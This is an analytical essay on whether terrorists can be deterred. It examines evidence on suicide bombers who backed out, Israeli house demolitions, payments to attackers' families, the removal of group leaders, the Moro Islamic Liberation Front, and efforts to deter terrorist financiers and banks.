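The organizers cared about failure. They told Merari and colleagues that they chose targets they could reach, and that the timing depended on having explosives, a candidate and a way through the curfews and roadblocks. The candidates seem to have cared less. In the withdrawals described in detail, the men talk about fear, their families and their futures, and none says he turned back because the attack might fail. Two other bombers showed little interest in success. One walked into a house on the edge of a village and killed a 65-year-old woman, and the other killed a shopkeeper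 alone in a grocery. Davis and Jenkins's first reply therefore fits the organizers better than the bombers.

Obstacles did affect bombers in another way, by giving them time to think. A man called Ramzi reached the Israeli border with his guide but could not find a taxi to Tel Aviv. While they waited, he thought about his widowed mother and the possible demolition of the family home, and decided to go back. An Israeli army curfew forced two other men to hide in a mosque. They had barely spoken before, but there they talked, found that both were frightened, and phoned the organizer to withdraw. He asked them to go on, then accepted their decision. In Tel Aviv, a bomber ran away when a security guard stopped him at a restaurant door, although his instructions were to detonate his belt if anyone stopped him.

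These cases suggest that a checkpoint can deter an attack even if it would probably have missed the bomb. Davis and Jenkins point out that if guards watch nine entrances and leave the tenth open, an attacker who knows about the tenth faces no risk. But if guards at all ten entrances each catch half of the attackers who try to enter there, nobody can plan around them, and the deterrent effect may be substantial.

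Organizers adapted to these obstacles. They kept preparation short, usually to two or three meetings, partly to avoid Israeli intelligence. They told bombers who could not get into Israel to come home and wait for another chance, and bombers already inside to pick another target. But they did not send anyone who had backed out a second time, because they considered such people unreliable. Replacements were sometimes hard to find. A Fatah organizer who had an explosive belt but no bomber found a candidate, who went home to say goodbye to his parents and never returned. The next candidate agreed, changed his mind, offered to find somebody else, and finally said he would go once his sick mother recovered, at which point the organizer gave up on him.

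### What happened after Israel demolished attackers' homes?

Davis and Jenkins's second reply, about families, has been tested much more directly. In October 2001, the Israeli army resumed demolishing the homes of people it linked to attacks, starting with the home of a bomber who had killed 21 people in Tel Aviv. This power dates from British emergency regulations of 1945, and Israel had used it on and off since 1967. The aim was to influence people who did not fear for themselves but cared about their relatives.

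*Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) combines Israeli Security Agency records on 150 suicide attackers with data on house demolitions from B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights organization, covering October 2000 to December 2005. It distinguishes punitive from precautionary demolitions. Punitive demolitions targeted the homes of people whom Israel suspected of involvement in violence, or had detained or convicted for it, including planners and helpers as well as bombers. Precautionary demolitions cleared houses because of their location, for example near the Egyptian border or beside a road that settlers used, regardless of what the occupants had done.

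The researchers counted how many suicide attackers came from each of 16 districts each month, and tested whether the number changed after demolitions there in the previous month. Once they allowed for lasting differences between districts and for changes from year to year, more punitive demolitions were associated with fewer suicide attackers. The raw figures show the opposite, which some critics cite as proof that demolitions backfire, but violent districts tend to have more of both.

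| | Punitive demolitions | Precautionary demolitions |
|---|---|---|
| Houses in the data | 628, from 2001 to 2005 | 1,172, in 2004 and 2005 |
| Reason for choosing the house | A resident's suspected or proven involvement in violence | Location |
| Attackers in the next month, per extra house | 5.9% fewer | 5.1% more |
| Attackers in the next month, per standard deviation | 11.7% fewer, for about two extra houses | 48.7% more, for about eight extra houses |

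In the last row, the effect of precautionary demolitions looks four times as large, mainly because their number varied more from month to month. Per house demolished, the two effects are about the same size but opposite in direction.

The finding on precautionary demolitions is also much less secure. It rests on two years with only 28 suicide attackers, and it is statistically significant only if the analysis leaves out Rafah, on the Egyptian border, where the army demolished 619 houses in 2004. With Rafah included, the estimate drops to about 2% per house and could easily be due to chance. In an analysis of individual towns and villages instead of districts, the effect was not significant with or without Rafah. The finding on punitive demolitions held up at both levels.

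Even punitive demolitions had only a brief effect. It was significant one month after a demolition, but by the second month it had shrunk by about two-thirds and was no longer distinguishable from zero. It also did not extend to other districts in the same region. If people were calmly weighing a known policy, we would expect a longer and wider effect, since the army could demolish an attacker's home in any district and in any month. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that potential attackers may have been shortsighted, or that people who regularly walked past the ruins felt humiliated into inaction.

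Other army actions at the same time could also explain the fall in attacks. The researchers accounted for curfews and killings, and found a similar effect after excluding house demolitions carried out in direct retaliation for a recent suicide attack. But they had no local figures on arrests, a serious gap because an arrest can prevent an attack without deterring anyone. They also could not tell whether attackers switched to guns or other methods, because they lacked data on where the attackers who used those methods came from.

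The interviews make the family explanation more plausible. Almost all the organizers told Merari and colleagues that their groups promised to rebuild candidates' homes, and the researchers concluded that candidates were deeply worried about demolition. The organizers all said they would continue even if their own families suffered, and four had already lost family homes. If the threat of demolition deterred anyone, it was therefore more likely the bomber than the organizer, which is the opposite of what the role-by-role idea implies.

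Benmelech and colleagues also found that each extra day of curfew was associated with about 6% more suicide attackers. So although a curfew gave two frightened men time to change their minds, curfews like it may have led others to volunteer. The researchers concluded that such measures had only a limited effect, and that political causes mostly determine when suicide campaigns begin and end.

### Is it acceptable to punish relatives?

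The people punished by house demolitions are usually not the attackers. According to B'Tselem, 4,073 people lived in the 628 houses that Israel demolished as punishment. Benmelech and colleagues call these demolitions "selective" because the army chose the houses of known offenders, but when the offender is a suicide bomber who has died, only the other residents suffer the loss.

Human rights organizations have argued before Israel's Supreme Court that the demolitions are a war crime because they punish innocent people for what others did. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupying power to destroy property unless military operations make this absolutely necessary. Israeli officials reply that the demolitions fall within that exception and that the army needs them to deter terrorism, especially suicide attacks. As of the study, the court had repeatedly declined to interfere with what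 it regarded as the army's operational judgment.

Israeli officials also say that relatives have contacted the army to stop an attack and save their homes. This is believable because eight of the ten organizers who answered a question about family opposition said they would have to cancel an attack if the bomber's family learned of it. They said the family would do anything to prevent it, even contact the Israeli authorities. But these answers also weaken the moral case for demolition. If organizers cancel the attacks that families discover, then most families of bombers who carry out attacks did not know about them. Punishing these families for failing to intervene makes little sense, and many parents would have intervened without any threat to the house.

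The benefits also look small beside the harm. By a rough calculation from the published averages, a 5.9% reduction in an average district means about one fewer attacker for every 110 houses demolished, and demolishing that many houses would leave about 700 people homeless. In Nablus, the town that produced the most attackers, the figure would be closer to one for every 36 houses. Suicide attacks in this period killed more than three people each on average, so someone who counts only lives might still favor the policy. Anyone who thinks the state may not deliberately harm innocent people to influence someone else would reject it even if it worked far better.

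*Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* argues that effective threats would have to go further, and lists killing terrorists' relatives among the options the United States would have to explore. The demolition study suggests that lesser harms can have some effect, but only for about a month. Davis and Jenkins's minimum proposal was to stop rewarding families, which raises fewer moral problems because it takes away nothing the family had before the attack.

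### Payments to attackers' families

Recruiters have offered money. Merari and colleagues describe a man called Salah who refused a suicide mission because he did not want to die. His recruiter then promised that his family would receive $25,000, and Salah said he would consider it. He agreed only after several more meetings and a period alone in a mosque reading verses on martyrdom. The researchers attribute his consent mainly to his difficulty refusing people he saw as authority figures. The money may have helped persuade him, but the case does not show that he would have refused without it.

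The largest dispute over such payments concerns the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank. For years it paid Palestinians in Israeli prisons, their families, and the families of people whom Israelis had killed in political violence. Critics call this "pay for slay". The Carnegie Endowment's *Palestinian Prisoner Payments* explains that supporters regard it as a social safety net under occupation. According to the Washington Institute's *Bridging the Verification Gap on PA Prisoner Payments*, American and Israeli officials objected especially that payments rose with the length of the sentence, and so usually with the severity of the offense. That scale could matter to an attacker who expects to survive, but a suicide bomber would care only about what his family receives after his death.

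In 2018, the US Congress passed the Taylor Force Act, named after an American whom a Palestinian attacker had killed in 2016. It halted about $165 million a year in aid until the Palestinian Authority stopped its payments to attackers and their families. In February 2025, the Authority's president, Mahmoud Abbas, decreed that a new welfare program would pay families according to need, without regard to imprisonment. Some families lost money. Central Florida Public Media's *Palestinian Authority tries to reform but one measure is sparking a backlash* (2026) describes a mother who received 1,400 shekels a month (about $440) after her son's death until the Authority stopped paying her.

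Whether the old system has ended is still disputed. In April 2026, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that the payments continued under another name. *Palestinian Prisoner Payment Reform* (Goldenberg and Spraragen, 2026), an explainer for the advocacy group J Street, notes that Rubio's figure of $156 million for 2025 came from the Israeli government. The Authority disputes his findings, and the explainer reports that an outside audit found aid now depends only on social and economic need. The United States and Israel rejected the audit, which the Authority had released in July. The Washington Institute explains that the auditors examined only the formal welfare program and did not look for hidden salaries, pensions or cash. American officials also pointed to a January 2026 notice in which a Palestinian commission told 52 released prisoners to update their bank details to keep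 receiving salaries. Later in the year, the Palestine News Network's *Israeli Study Claims* (2026) relayed an Israeli research center's allegation that prisoners were still receiving more than 20 million shekels a month. The aid restrictions remained in force as of August.

People also disagree about what the reform should achieve. According to The Times of Israel's *Mideast official*, Israel argued that the families of prisoners and slain attackers should get nothing from the Authority, however poor they are. A program based purely on need gives a family no special reward for an attack, although losing a breadwinner might make the family poor enough to qualify. Israel's proposal would go further and deny the family help that an equally poor neighbor could still receive. That would punish the family, which raises the same objection as demolition, though in a milder form.

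All of this evidence is about whether money still reaches the families. It does not show whether the payments ever persuaded anyone to attack, or whether ending them would prevent attacks.

### The person or the final moment?

More than a third of the candidates in the court records backed out, so "undeterrable" is a poor description of suicide attackers in general, though it fairly describes some, such as those who mainly want to die. Even in the final moment, when many of the candidates were most afraid, a guard, a delay or a thought of home can still stop an attack, although a threat of prison or death adds little by then. Most of the fear that turned these people back did not come from government threats, so their withdrawals are better evidence that attackers can change their minds than that governments know how to make them do so.

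Nine of the 14 organizers said outright that they were unwilling to carry out a suicide attack themselves. One explained, "For me life is something basic." Pape's argument about people willing to die does not apply to the organizers, but they were ready to carry on after losing their homes, so wanting to live did not make them easy to deter.

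## Do leaders respond to threats?

A terrorist group's leaders may be even more committed than the men who organize its attacks, and governments have often tried to kill or arrest them. A group can weaken after losing a leader because it has lost his skill and authority, so its decline alone does not show that leaders respond to threats. A threat works only if a leader who is still alive and free makes a different choice because of it. One killing can both remove a leader and frighten his successor, so evidence about threats has to come from what the surviving leaders do.

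### Can a state deter someone it is trying to destroy?

Davis and Jenkins could not see what the United States could offer a group it had set out to destroy. Wilner (2008), in *Global Counterterrorism*, raises the same problem about al-Qaeda's leaders, who had little reason to think that American forces would stop hunting them if they called off their attacks. A leader who thinks the Americans have a 60% chance of killing him if he keeps attacking, and a 55% chance if he stops, has little reason to stop, like a sympathizer who expects to be arrested whatever he does.

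Wilner still thinks states can gain leverage over organizations they hope to defeat. In a separate article, he observes that threats can reach many people besides the main enemy, which is the reason for working role by role. He also borrows the idea of "intra-war deterrence", in which a state deters an adversary from a particular act or form of warfare while openly fighting it. If the leader in the example believes that using a chemical weapon would raise the chance of his death from 60% to 95%, then 35 percentage points of that risk depend on his choice, even though nobody has offered to spare him. States have shown such restraint toward each other. Trager and Zagorcheva mention that the two sides in the Second World War did not use chemical weapons against each other, and that the Korean War stayed within geographical limits.

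Their example involving a non-state group is Hezbollah in the 1990s. Israel and its local ally, the South Lebanon Army, were fighting Hezbollah in southern Lebanon, and both sides answered successful attacks by hitting civilians. In 1996 Israel tried to break Hezbollah with air strikes and artillery. About 400,000 Lebanese fled north, and the dead included 102 civilians sheltering in a United Nations compound. Hezbollah fired rockets into northern Israel throughout the operation. The American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, brokered an agreement that ended the operation. Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel and its ally promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. Hezbollah kept fighting in southern Lebanon, but Trager and Zagorcheva judged about a decade later that the agreement had generally held.

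Hezbollah's leaders gained something from the agreement because Israel also accepted limits, so it is hard to tell how much of their restraint came from fear and how much from what they gained. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that a deterrent needs both. The restraint also didn't last. In the summer of 2006, a few months after their article appeared, Hezbollah fired thousands of rockets into Israel during a war between the two.

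Payne, Bar and colleagues (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercion of Non-State Actors*, found a similar pattern in ten conflicts, from the Barbary pirates of the 1780s to Hezbollah, Hamas and the Chechen separatists. They counted deterrence as successful if a group could still attack but refrained, at least for a time. By that standard, some leaders could be deterred. But the states usually set out to eliminate the group, seldom to deter it, and found by trial and error a mixture of threats, defenses and sometimes inducements that changed its leaders' behavior. No mixture worked everywhere, and in some cases the attacks resumed when circumstances changed.

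Some leaders did hold back while a state was trying to defeat them, which is evidence against the strong form of the objection but weaker evidence that threats were the reason. A leader may stop attacking because he is short of money, because his supporters are tired, or because he is preparing something larger. Trager and Zagorcheva call the last of these "temporary deterrence" and warn that it can make a state complacent before a worse attack. More generally, Wilner notes that a deterrent success leaves nothing to observe. To show that deterrence worked, a researcher needs evidence that the leader was considering an attack and that someone was trying to deter him.

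Leaders may not believe a state that rarely carries out its threats. Between 1983 and 1998, the United States retaliated militarily for only three of roughly 2,400 anti-American terrorist incidents. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that bin Laden may have taken this restraint, along with the American withdrawals from Beirut and Somalia, as a sign that the country would not bear the burden of a stronger response. Governments may therefore have to use force to make a threat believable, but the more force they use, the harder it is for a leader to believe that they would ever stop.

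Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that a state can get around this by reserving its main effort for whichever groups prove most dangerous. If two groups know this, each has a reason to be slightly less violent than the other, and neither can trust the other to keep to a joint plan. The idea is ingenious, but it gives the group already at the top of the list little reason to be less violent. After September 11, for example, al-Qaida's leaders had little reason to expect that they would stop being a main target.

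### What happens when governments remove leaders?

Researchers have studied the removal of leaders, often called "decapitation", far more systematically than threats against them. They disagree about whether it works.

The political scientist Jenna Jordan examined 298 incidents from 1945 onward in which governments targeted leaders, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. Her paper, *When Heads Roll* (2009), found that groups that lost leaders collapsed less often than groups that did not (53% versus 70%, according to The Dish's *Cutting The Head Off The Snake*, 2011). The Dish also reports that targeting leaders became more counterproductive as groups got older. Groups that survived could also become more lethal as younger, more radical leaders took over, according to Wilson Quarterly (2010).

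Two articles published together in 2012 reached the opposite conclusion. Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* studied 207 terrorist groups from 1970 onward and found that those that lost a leader ended at a higher rate. Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* compared successful and failed attempts to remove leaders in military campaigns against insurgents.

| Study | Cases | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
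| Jordan, *When Heads Roll* | 298 incidents, 1945–2004 | Whether the group collapsed | 53% of groups that lost leaders collapsed, against 70% of the others |
| Price | 207 groups, from 1970 | Rate at which groups ended | Higher for groups that lost a leader, with the largest effect early in a group's life |
| Johnston | 118 attempts in 90 campaigns, 1975–2003, of which 46 succeeded | Length and result of the campaign, and number of attacks | After successful attempts, campaigns were likelier to end quickly and attacks were likelier to fall |

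The 17-point gap between 53% and 70% could appear even if removing leaders had no effect or slightly hastened collapse, because a group that collapses early has little time in which to lose a leader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in each of ten years a group has a 10% chance of ending and a separate 10% chance of losing its leader, and that losing a leader has no effect. By the end, about three-quarters of the groups that never lost a leader will have collapsed, compared with about half of those that lost one. Price's rate can avoid this problem because it compares only groups that have survived so far.

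Governments also do not target leaders at random times. Removing leaders will look more effective than it is if governments tend to catch the leaders of groups that are already falling apart, and less effective than it is if they turn to it when they are losing. According to a policy brief in International Security, Johnston dealt with this by using failed attempts. Attempts often fail by accident, as when a leader happens to leave a building early, so campaigns with a failed attempt should otherwise resemble those with a successful one. Johnston complained that security scholars had relied entirely on "no-variance designs", meaning studies in which every case has the same supposed cause. That is a little unfair to Jordan, who did report a figure for groups that kept their leaders, but Johnston's comparison is the better test of what losing a leader does.

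Johnston's method is less useful to someone deciding whether to attempt a killing at all. An air strike may kill bystanders and enrage supporters whether it hits or misses its target, and a miss may also make the surviving leader a hero. Comparing hits with misses cancels out the effects they share. The method could therefore show that hitting the target is better than missing it even in a conflict where the government would have done better not to fire.

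The three studies also measure different things, as Jordan pointed out in *Article Review 15*, her review of the two later ones. A group can survive for decades while carrying out fewer attacks, or dissolve while its members join something worse. So Jordan's finding about collapse and Johnston's about attacks could both be right.

Studies agree more about age. Jordan found that removing leaders was more counterproductive against older groups, and International Security's summary of Price's work, *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*, also recommends acting early. Price argues that leaders of terrorist groups are unusually important and hard to succeed because the groups are violent, secretive and built on shared values. An older group has had longer to train deputies and settle how it chooses a new leader, so its leaders are probably more replaceable.

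Later work has refined the disagreement without ending it. Jordan's *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (2014) focuses on why some groups survive the loss of their leaders. Her later book examines why removal works in some cases and fails in others, and a reviewer for War on the Rocks thought the effects probably depend on the situation. Price, whose later book covers hundreds of leadership changes in more than 200 groups, maintains that losing top leaders shortens a group's life but allows that it may have bad effects in the short term. Good Authority ranked political scientists' findings from most to least optimistic and saw little consensus.

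None of these studies was designed to measure fear, but Johnston's comparison offers a clue. A leader who narrowly escapes a missile has seen that the government can reach him. If attacks declined mainly because leaders were afraid, a failed attempt should reduce them about as much as a successful one. Attacks were more likely to decline after successes, which suggests that losing the leader mattered in itself. Near misses may still have frightened leaders into doing less than they otherwise would have, but the comparison cannot detect an effect that successes and failures share.

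### Threatening the cause instead of the man

It is hard to deter a leader by threatening his life and money if he would give up both for his cause. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore recommend threatening the cause itself. Under the qC > pB rule, stronger commitment normally raises only B, the value of success. But if the punishment would set back the cause, stronger commitment also raises C, the harm of punishment. A devoted leader might then refuse to run even a modest risk of that punishment.

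The state can sometimes do this without finding the leader. It can send money and weapons to the government he is fighting, support his rivals, restrict his fundraising, or press other states not to make concessions to him.

For the threat to deter, the state must also be able to accept part of what the group wants. Trager and Zagorcheva think this rules out al-Qaida's core but few other groups. When they wrote, the State Department listed 42 foreign terrorist organizations, and the great majority were more interested in a local conflict than in fighting the United States. Such a group might help al-Qaida in return for money or training, but this would be foolish if it brought the United States into the local conflict against it.

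A state gains leverage from a concession it can take back, such as staying out of a local war that it could enter later. Releasing captured fighters gives it no leverage, because the state cannot easily undo the release and highly committed fighters do not fear recapture. Any concession may also encourage other groups to demand one, so the state has to make clear why it is treating one group differently.

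Attacking local groups regardless of what they do could have the opposite effect, because it gives them a common enemy and less to lose at home. Trager and Zagorcheva think Egypt's success in crushing Islamic Jihad may have been one reason its founder, Ayman al-Zawahiri, turned to foreign targets and allied with bin Laden.

### The Moro Islamic Liberation Front

Their main test of the idea is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), a Muslim rebel movement in the southern Philippines. It began as a faction of the older Moro National Liberation Front. In 1977 Hashim Salamat failed to win the leadership of that older group but kept the loyalty of several thousand fighters, who took the name MILF in 1984. When the older group signed a peace agreement in 1996, the MILF stayed out, and within a month it was fighting government troops.

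In 2000, Philippine President Joseph Estrada ordered an all-out offensive against the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF). The army captured the group's main base, Camp Abubakar, but the MILF kept fighting for greater autonomy. Trager and Zagorcheva took this as a sign that the group was highly motivated, and concluded that the government would need either much more force than it had or a political offer that it could later withdraw.

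The MILF had also worked with more dangerous groups. According to Western and Asian intelligence sources, it opened Camp Abubakar to foreign fighters at bin Laden's request, and foreigners trained at three other camps in the 1990s. A bomb maker from Jemaah Islamiah, the Southeast Asian network behind the 2002 Bali bombing, taught at an MILF camp. Trager and Zagorcheva consider the case a good test because this history shows that the MILF's leaders were willing to cooperate with such groups under some circumstances, so a blanket refusal to cooperate can't explain their later restraint.

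After September 11, the United States and the Philippines combined threats with an offer.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | The MILF condemns the attacks on the United States and rejects a Taliban call for holy war |
| November 2001 | The MILF and the Philippine government agree to a ceasefire and begin negotiating |
| January–July 2002 | American and Philippine troops attack Abu Sayyaf, another armed group in the south |
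| May 2002 | The government and the MILF create a joint group to act against criminals in MILF areas |
| November 2002 | The MILF promises to help arrest about 100 suspected al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah operatives |
| May 2003 | The American ambassador warns publicly that the MILF will be considered terrorist if it continues acts of terrorism |
| October 2003 | News reports say the MILF's area could lose $30 million in American aid unless the group cuts its links to Jemaah Islamiah |
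| December 2004 | The two sides agree on how the joint group will operate |

The threatened listing as a foreign terrorist organization would have restricted the MILF's fundraising abroad. American troops were already helping the Philippine army nearby, so the group's leaders could also imagine having to fight them. The leaders also had something to gain from a bargain, since the Philippine government seemed willing to grant much of the autonomy they wanted and the United States had little reason to object.

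The leaders then changed their behavior in ways outsiders could see. They warned Abu Sayyaf's members to stay out of MILF territory and helped the army find them. They also supplied intelligence on the Pentagon Gang, a kidnapping group that had broken away from the MILF in 2001, including on their own former members. This is better evidence than silence would have been, because a rebel leader had something to lose by helping the army against other Muslim fighters.

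The order of events fits the theory less well. The MILF promised to help with arrests six months before the ambassador's public warning and nearly a year before the reported threat to aid. Trager and Zagorcheva suppose that officials had made other threats privately, and the press was already reporting in November 2002 that the United States was interested in listing the MILF as a terrorist group. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the case depends partly on threats that nobody has documented.

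It is also uncertain how completely the cooperation ended. Philippine officials had changed their account of the MILF's foreign links before, apparently to suit the government's political needs. Jemaah Islamiah was still working with the MILF, according to the headline of an October 2003 news report that Trager and Zagorcheva cite. The leadership's promise may have taken time to reach local commanders, or some may have ignored it.

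### Would the MILF have changed course anyway?

The leaders may simply not have wanted to fight the United States. They condemned the September 11 attacks within days, before anyone had made a specific threat, though they could easily have guessed what would happen to them if they supported al-Qaida. Their quarrel was with the Philippine government over autonomy, and foreign fighters had been useful to them mainly in that conflict.

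They may also have had less to offer al-Qaida. The army captured Camp Abubakar, where foreigners had trained, more than a year before September 11. If losing the camp reduced their cooperation with al-Qaida, then physical force explains part of the change that Trager and Zagorcheva attribute to deterrence.

The promise of autonomy could explain most of the group's change in behavior without any threat. Trager and Zagorcheva concede that peace talks had started several years before September 11, so they can only speculate about how much the threats improved the talks. They are more confident that the threats ended cooperation with al-Qaida. Separating the effects of the offer and the threat would require a similar group that received only the offer.

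Abu Sayyaf, which they use for comparison, was treated quite differently. About 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers took part in a 2002 operation against it. They killed several hundred of the group's members, but most of its leaders survived, it moved from one island to another, and a later bombing killed an American soldier. Two of the three hostages the operation was meant to free died. Trager and Zagorcheva use this to show what fighting the MILF might have looked like on a larger scale. But Abu Sayyaf was a much smaller group that seemed mainly interested in ransom money. It had few political goals that anyone could satisfy or threaten, so its response is weak evidence of how the MILF would have responded to force alone.

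I think the most likely explanation is that local ambitions made the MILF's leaders receptive, the government's offer gave them something to protect, and the threat made helping al-Qaida riskier.

 The evidence fits that explanation at least as well as one based on threats alone.

### From rebels to rival parties

The bargain outlasted the war on terror. In 2014 the government and the MILF signed a peace accord that promised a larger and more powerful autonomous region, the Bangsamoro, in exchange for the group disarming its 40,000 fighters. A regional parliament followed in 2019, according to *An historic poll puts peace to the test in the Philippines* (Engelbrecht, 2026). Philippine presidents appointed its members, with slightly more than half the seats reserved for the MILF, and the first election was held after four postponements.

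Residents finally voted in September 2026. Two rival parties with roots in the MILF won 61 of the 80 seats, according to ABC News' *Former Muslim rebels lead results in first election* (2026). One belonged to the MILF's chairman, Murad Ebrahim, and the other to its former military chief, Abdulraof Macacua. On October 30 the new parliament chose Macacua over Murad as chief minister by 51 votes to 27, according to Asian Journal News' *Macacua elected Bangsamoro chief minister as first regular Parliament takes office* (2026).

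Peace with the MILF did not keep other militants out of the region. In 2017 fighters linked to Islamic State seized the city of Marawi, and the five-month battle to retake it killed more than 1,100 people, most of them militants. According to ABC News, a Philippine offensive with American support later weakened such groups. Deterring the MILF's leaders could at best deny these groups one partner.

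Disarmament is also unfinished. By October 2026, 26,145 MILF fighters had gone through the process and 13,855 had not, according to *Bangsamoro peace process ‘sufficiently off-track’ as normalization lags* (Galaura, 2026). The group had given up 4,625 weapons and still had 2,575 to hand over. A political scientist quoted in *Expert* (Murcia, 2026) warned that the peace could unravel unless the two sides complete the disarmament and sign a final exit agreement before June 2028. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. met MILF leaders in early November to discuss how to sustain the peace (Guay, 2026, *Marcos meets MILF leaders to advance peace process in BARMM*).

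The unfinished disarmament shows that both sides can withhold concessions. While presidents appointed the region's government, they could take away part of what the MILF had won, as Manila did in March 2025 when it replaced Murad with Macacua as chief minister. An elected parliament is harder to take back, so Manila has less to threaten the MILF with. The MILF still has nearly 14,000 fighters it can decline to disarm.

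## Were financiers and suppliers easier to deter?

A rebel leader may give up a dangerous ally to protect a political bargain. Financiers have more ordinary things to protect, according to Stuart Levey, who led the US Treasury's office for combating terrorist financing. On May 4, 2005, he told a congressional hearing, published as *Starving Terrorists of Money* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2006), that operatives may be willing to die for their ideology but that financiers "typically have something to lose, whether it is property, occupation, family or social position". He also said government reporting confirmed that once-willing donors were now "thinking twice or balking altogether". Davis and Jenkins had suggested three years earlier that financiers had much the same things to lose, but Levey claimed that the threat had worked.

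### What evidence did Levey have?

In that testimony, Levey named no donor who had stopped giving and offered no numbers. The reporting he mentioned was probably intelligence he could not show in public, and he was judging his own office's work. Two months later he told senators that al-Qaeda and Hamas were "feeling the pinch", but also that private Saudi donors might be a significant source of money for terrorists, including insurgents in Iraq (Senate Banking Committee, *Money Laundering and Terror Financing Issues in the Middle East*, 2006). Both statements could be true if some donors had stopped and others had not.

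Levey gave a fuller account in April 2006, in *A Current Assessment of Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing Threats and Countermeasures*. He said the meaningful signs of progress, such as reports of terrorist cells struggling to raise money or pay salaries, were hard to count. In at least one recent case, he said, a terrorist organization had indicated that it lacked the money for sophisticated attacks. He did not identify the organization or say whether frightened donors were the reason.

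Levey acknowledged that the rest of the evidence was ambiguous. The average transaction that the Treasury learned about had become smaller. This might mean that less money was reaching terrorists, that they were splitting payments to avoid interception, or that they were moving their money outside the banks. Levey argued that any of these would show that the government was having an effect. That is fair, since a donor who splits a payment to avoid interception is responding to the threat. But that donor is still giving, and only a fall in the total would suggest that donors were giving less.

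Even a donor with a lot to lose may feel safe if nobody is likely to punish him. At the 2005 U.S. House hearing, Representative Brad Sherman said that Saudi Arabia did not consider Hamas a terrorist organization. The chairwoman, Sue Kelly, mentioned reports that the Saudi chief justice had encouraged donations to insurgents in Iraq. In the decision rule, a rich Saudi who gave to Hamas may have had a high C, the harm of punishment, but a q close to zero at home. Levey told the senators that Saudi cooperation had increased after bombings in Riyadh in May 2003. The same donor may therefore have been easier to deter from funding al-Qaeda, which was attacking his own country, than from funding Hamas.

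### Freezing assets and prosecuting donors

Levey's main tool was designation, a public listing that freezes a person's or group's assets and bans dealings with them. By April 2006 the Treasury had designated more than 40 charities around the world. When it froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity it accused of supporting Hamas, the FBI carried out a search at the same moment. KindHearts said the freeze covered more than $1 million.

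Anthony Wayne, a State Department official, told the July 2005 Senate Banking Committee hearing that designation makes money harder to collect and move, alerts donors who thought they were supporting a good cause, and makes people who knew the truth more cautious. Only the added caution is deterrence. Levitt (2010) explains in *Anti-Money Laundering* that charitable fronts attract many donors who believe they are paying for humanitarian work. If donations to a charity stop after its designation, some donors may be afraid, others may have learned where their money was going, and others may have no legal way to send it.

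Designation can also cause backlash. In a 2006 speech in The Hague (*Prepared Remarks by Under Secretary Stuart Levey*), Levey said that some foreign officials preferred to handle donors quietly, partly because they feared that a donor's community would rally around him. Levey called this dangerously shortsighted because it often leaves the donor free to keep paying for violence abroad and gives up the chance to frighten other donors. He did not say how often communities had rallied.

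American prosecutors can also charge donors. US law forbids anyone to knowingly give a designated foreign terrorist organization material support, which includes money, goods, services and training. Prosecutors must prove that the helper knew the government had designated the group or knew that it engaged in terrorism, but not that the helper intended to further its violence. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld this ban even against people who wanted to teach two designated groups how to resolve disputes peacefully. The Court reasoned that help with peaceful activities can free resources for violent ones and make a group look legitimate. People may still speak in a group's favor if they act independently of it.

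Prosecutors accused the Holy Land Foundation, a Muslim charity in the United States, of supporting Hamas. According to OMB Watch, a watchdog group that defended nonprofits, the prosecutors admitted at trial that all the funds had gone to charity. The first trial ended without a conviction, but in 2008 a second jury convicted the foundation and five of its leaders. A financier can therefore face a long prison sentence even if his money paid only for food and schooling. This makes the threat more severe, but it also frightens people who don't want to pay for violence.

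### Why banks gave in so easily

The Treasury could also threaten the banks that moved the money. Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets it name a foreign bank as a money laundering concern and forbid American banks to hold accounts for that bank, which cuts it off from the US financial system. In September 2005 the Treasury took the first step against Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau that it accused of handling illicit North Korean money. Levey said other banks then looked harder at their own customers and ended or refused such business.

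Banks also acted without a direct order. Levey told Congress that some foreign banks were checking customers against the American list, though their own countries' laws did not require it. The Swiss bank UBS announced that it would stop all business with Iran and Syria. This example involves governments rather than secret donors, but it still shows a bank changing its behavior.

These are the clearest signs of deterrence in Levey's evidence, and the decision rule explains why banks were so easy to deter. A bank has no commitment to the cause, and it earns the same fee whether or not an attack succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a charity's account brings in $2,000 a year, and the bank's managers think there is a one in 100,000 chance that it will involve the bank in a terrorism case costing $1 billion. The expected loss is $10,000, five times the income, so the bank does better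 to close the account even though the charity is almost certainly innocent. Because such a small risk is enough to deter banks, it is hard to deter them from serving terrorists without also deterring them from serving innocent customers.

### Does more money lead to more attacks?

Deterring financiers does little good if terrorists can manage on very little money. The United Nations estimated that the 1998 truck bombings of two American embassies in East Africa cost $50,000 or less, and the 2004 Madrid train bombings about $10,000. One rich sympathizer who was not afraid could pay for either. Levey answered that an organization also has to pay for training, safe havens, false documents, salaries and support for operatives' families.

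*Terrorism Financing, Recruitment, and Attacks* (Limodio 2022) offers much better evidence on whether money matters. It uses an accidental feature of how Pakistan collects zakat, the share of wealth that Islam requires Muslims to give to charity if they can afford it. At the start of Ramadan, the government collects some zakat itself by taking 2.5% of the money in Sunni Muslims' bank accounts. It exempts accounts below a threshold, which it sets at the price of about 612 grams of silver and announces only two days beforehand.

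When silver is expensive, the threshold rises and fewer people pay. A Sunni saver with $250 in the bank would pay $6.25 if silver cost $9 an ounce, its average over the period, and nothing if it cost $16. People who are exempt from the levy tend to give more to charity themselves. Some Pakistani charities have links to terrorist groups, so some of the extra money can reach those groups. The world price of silver has little to do with conditions in any particular Pakistani city, so the timing of the extra money is close to random, as it would be in an experiment.

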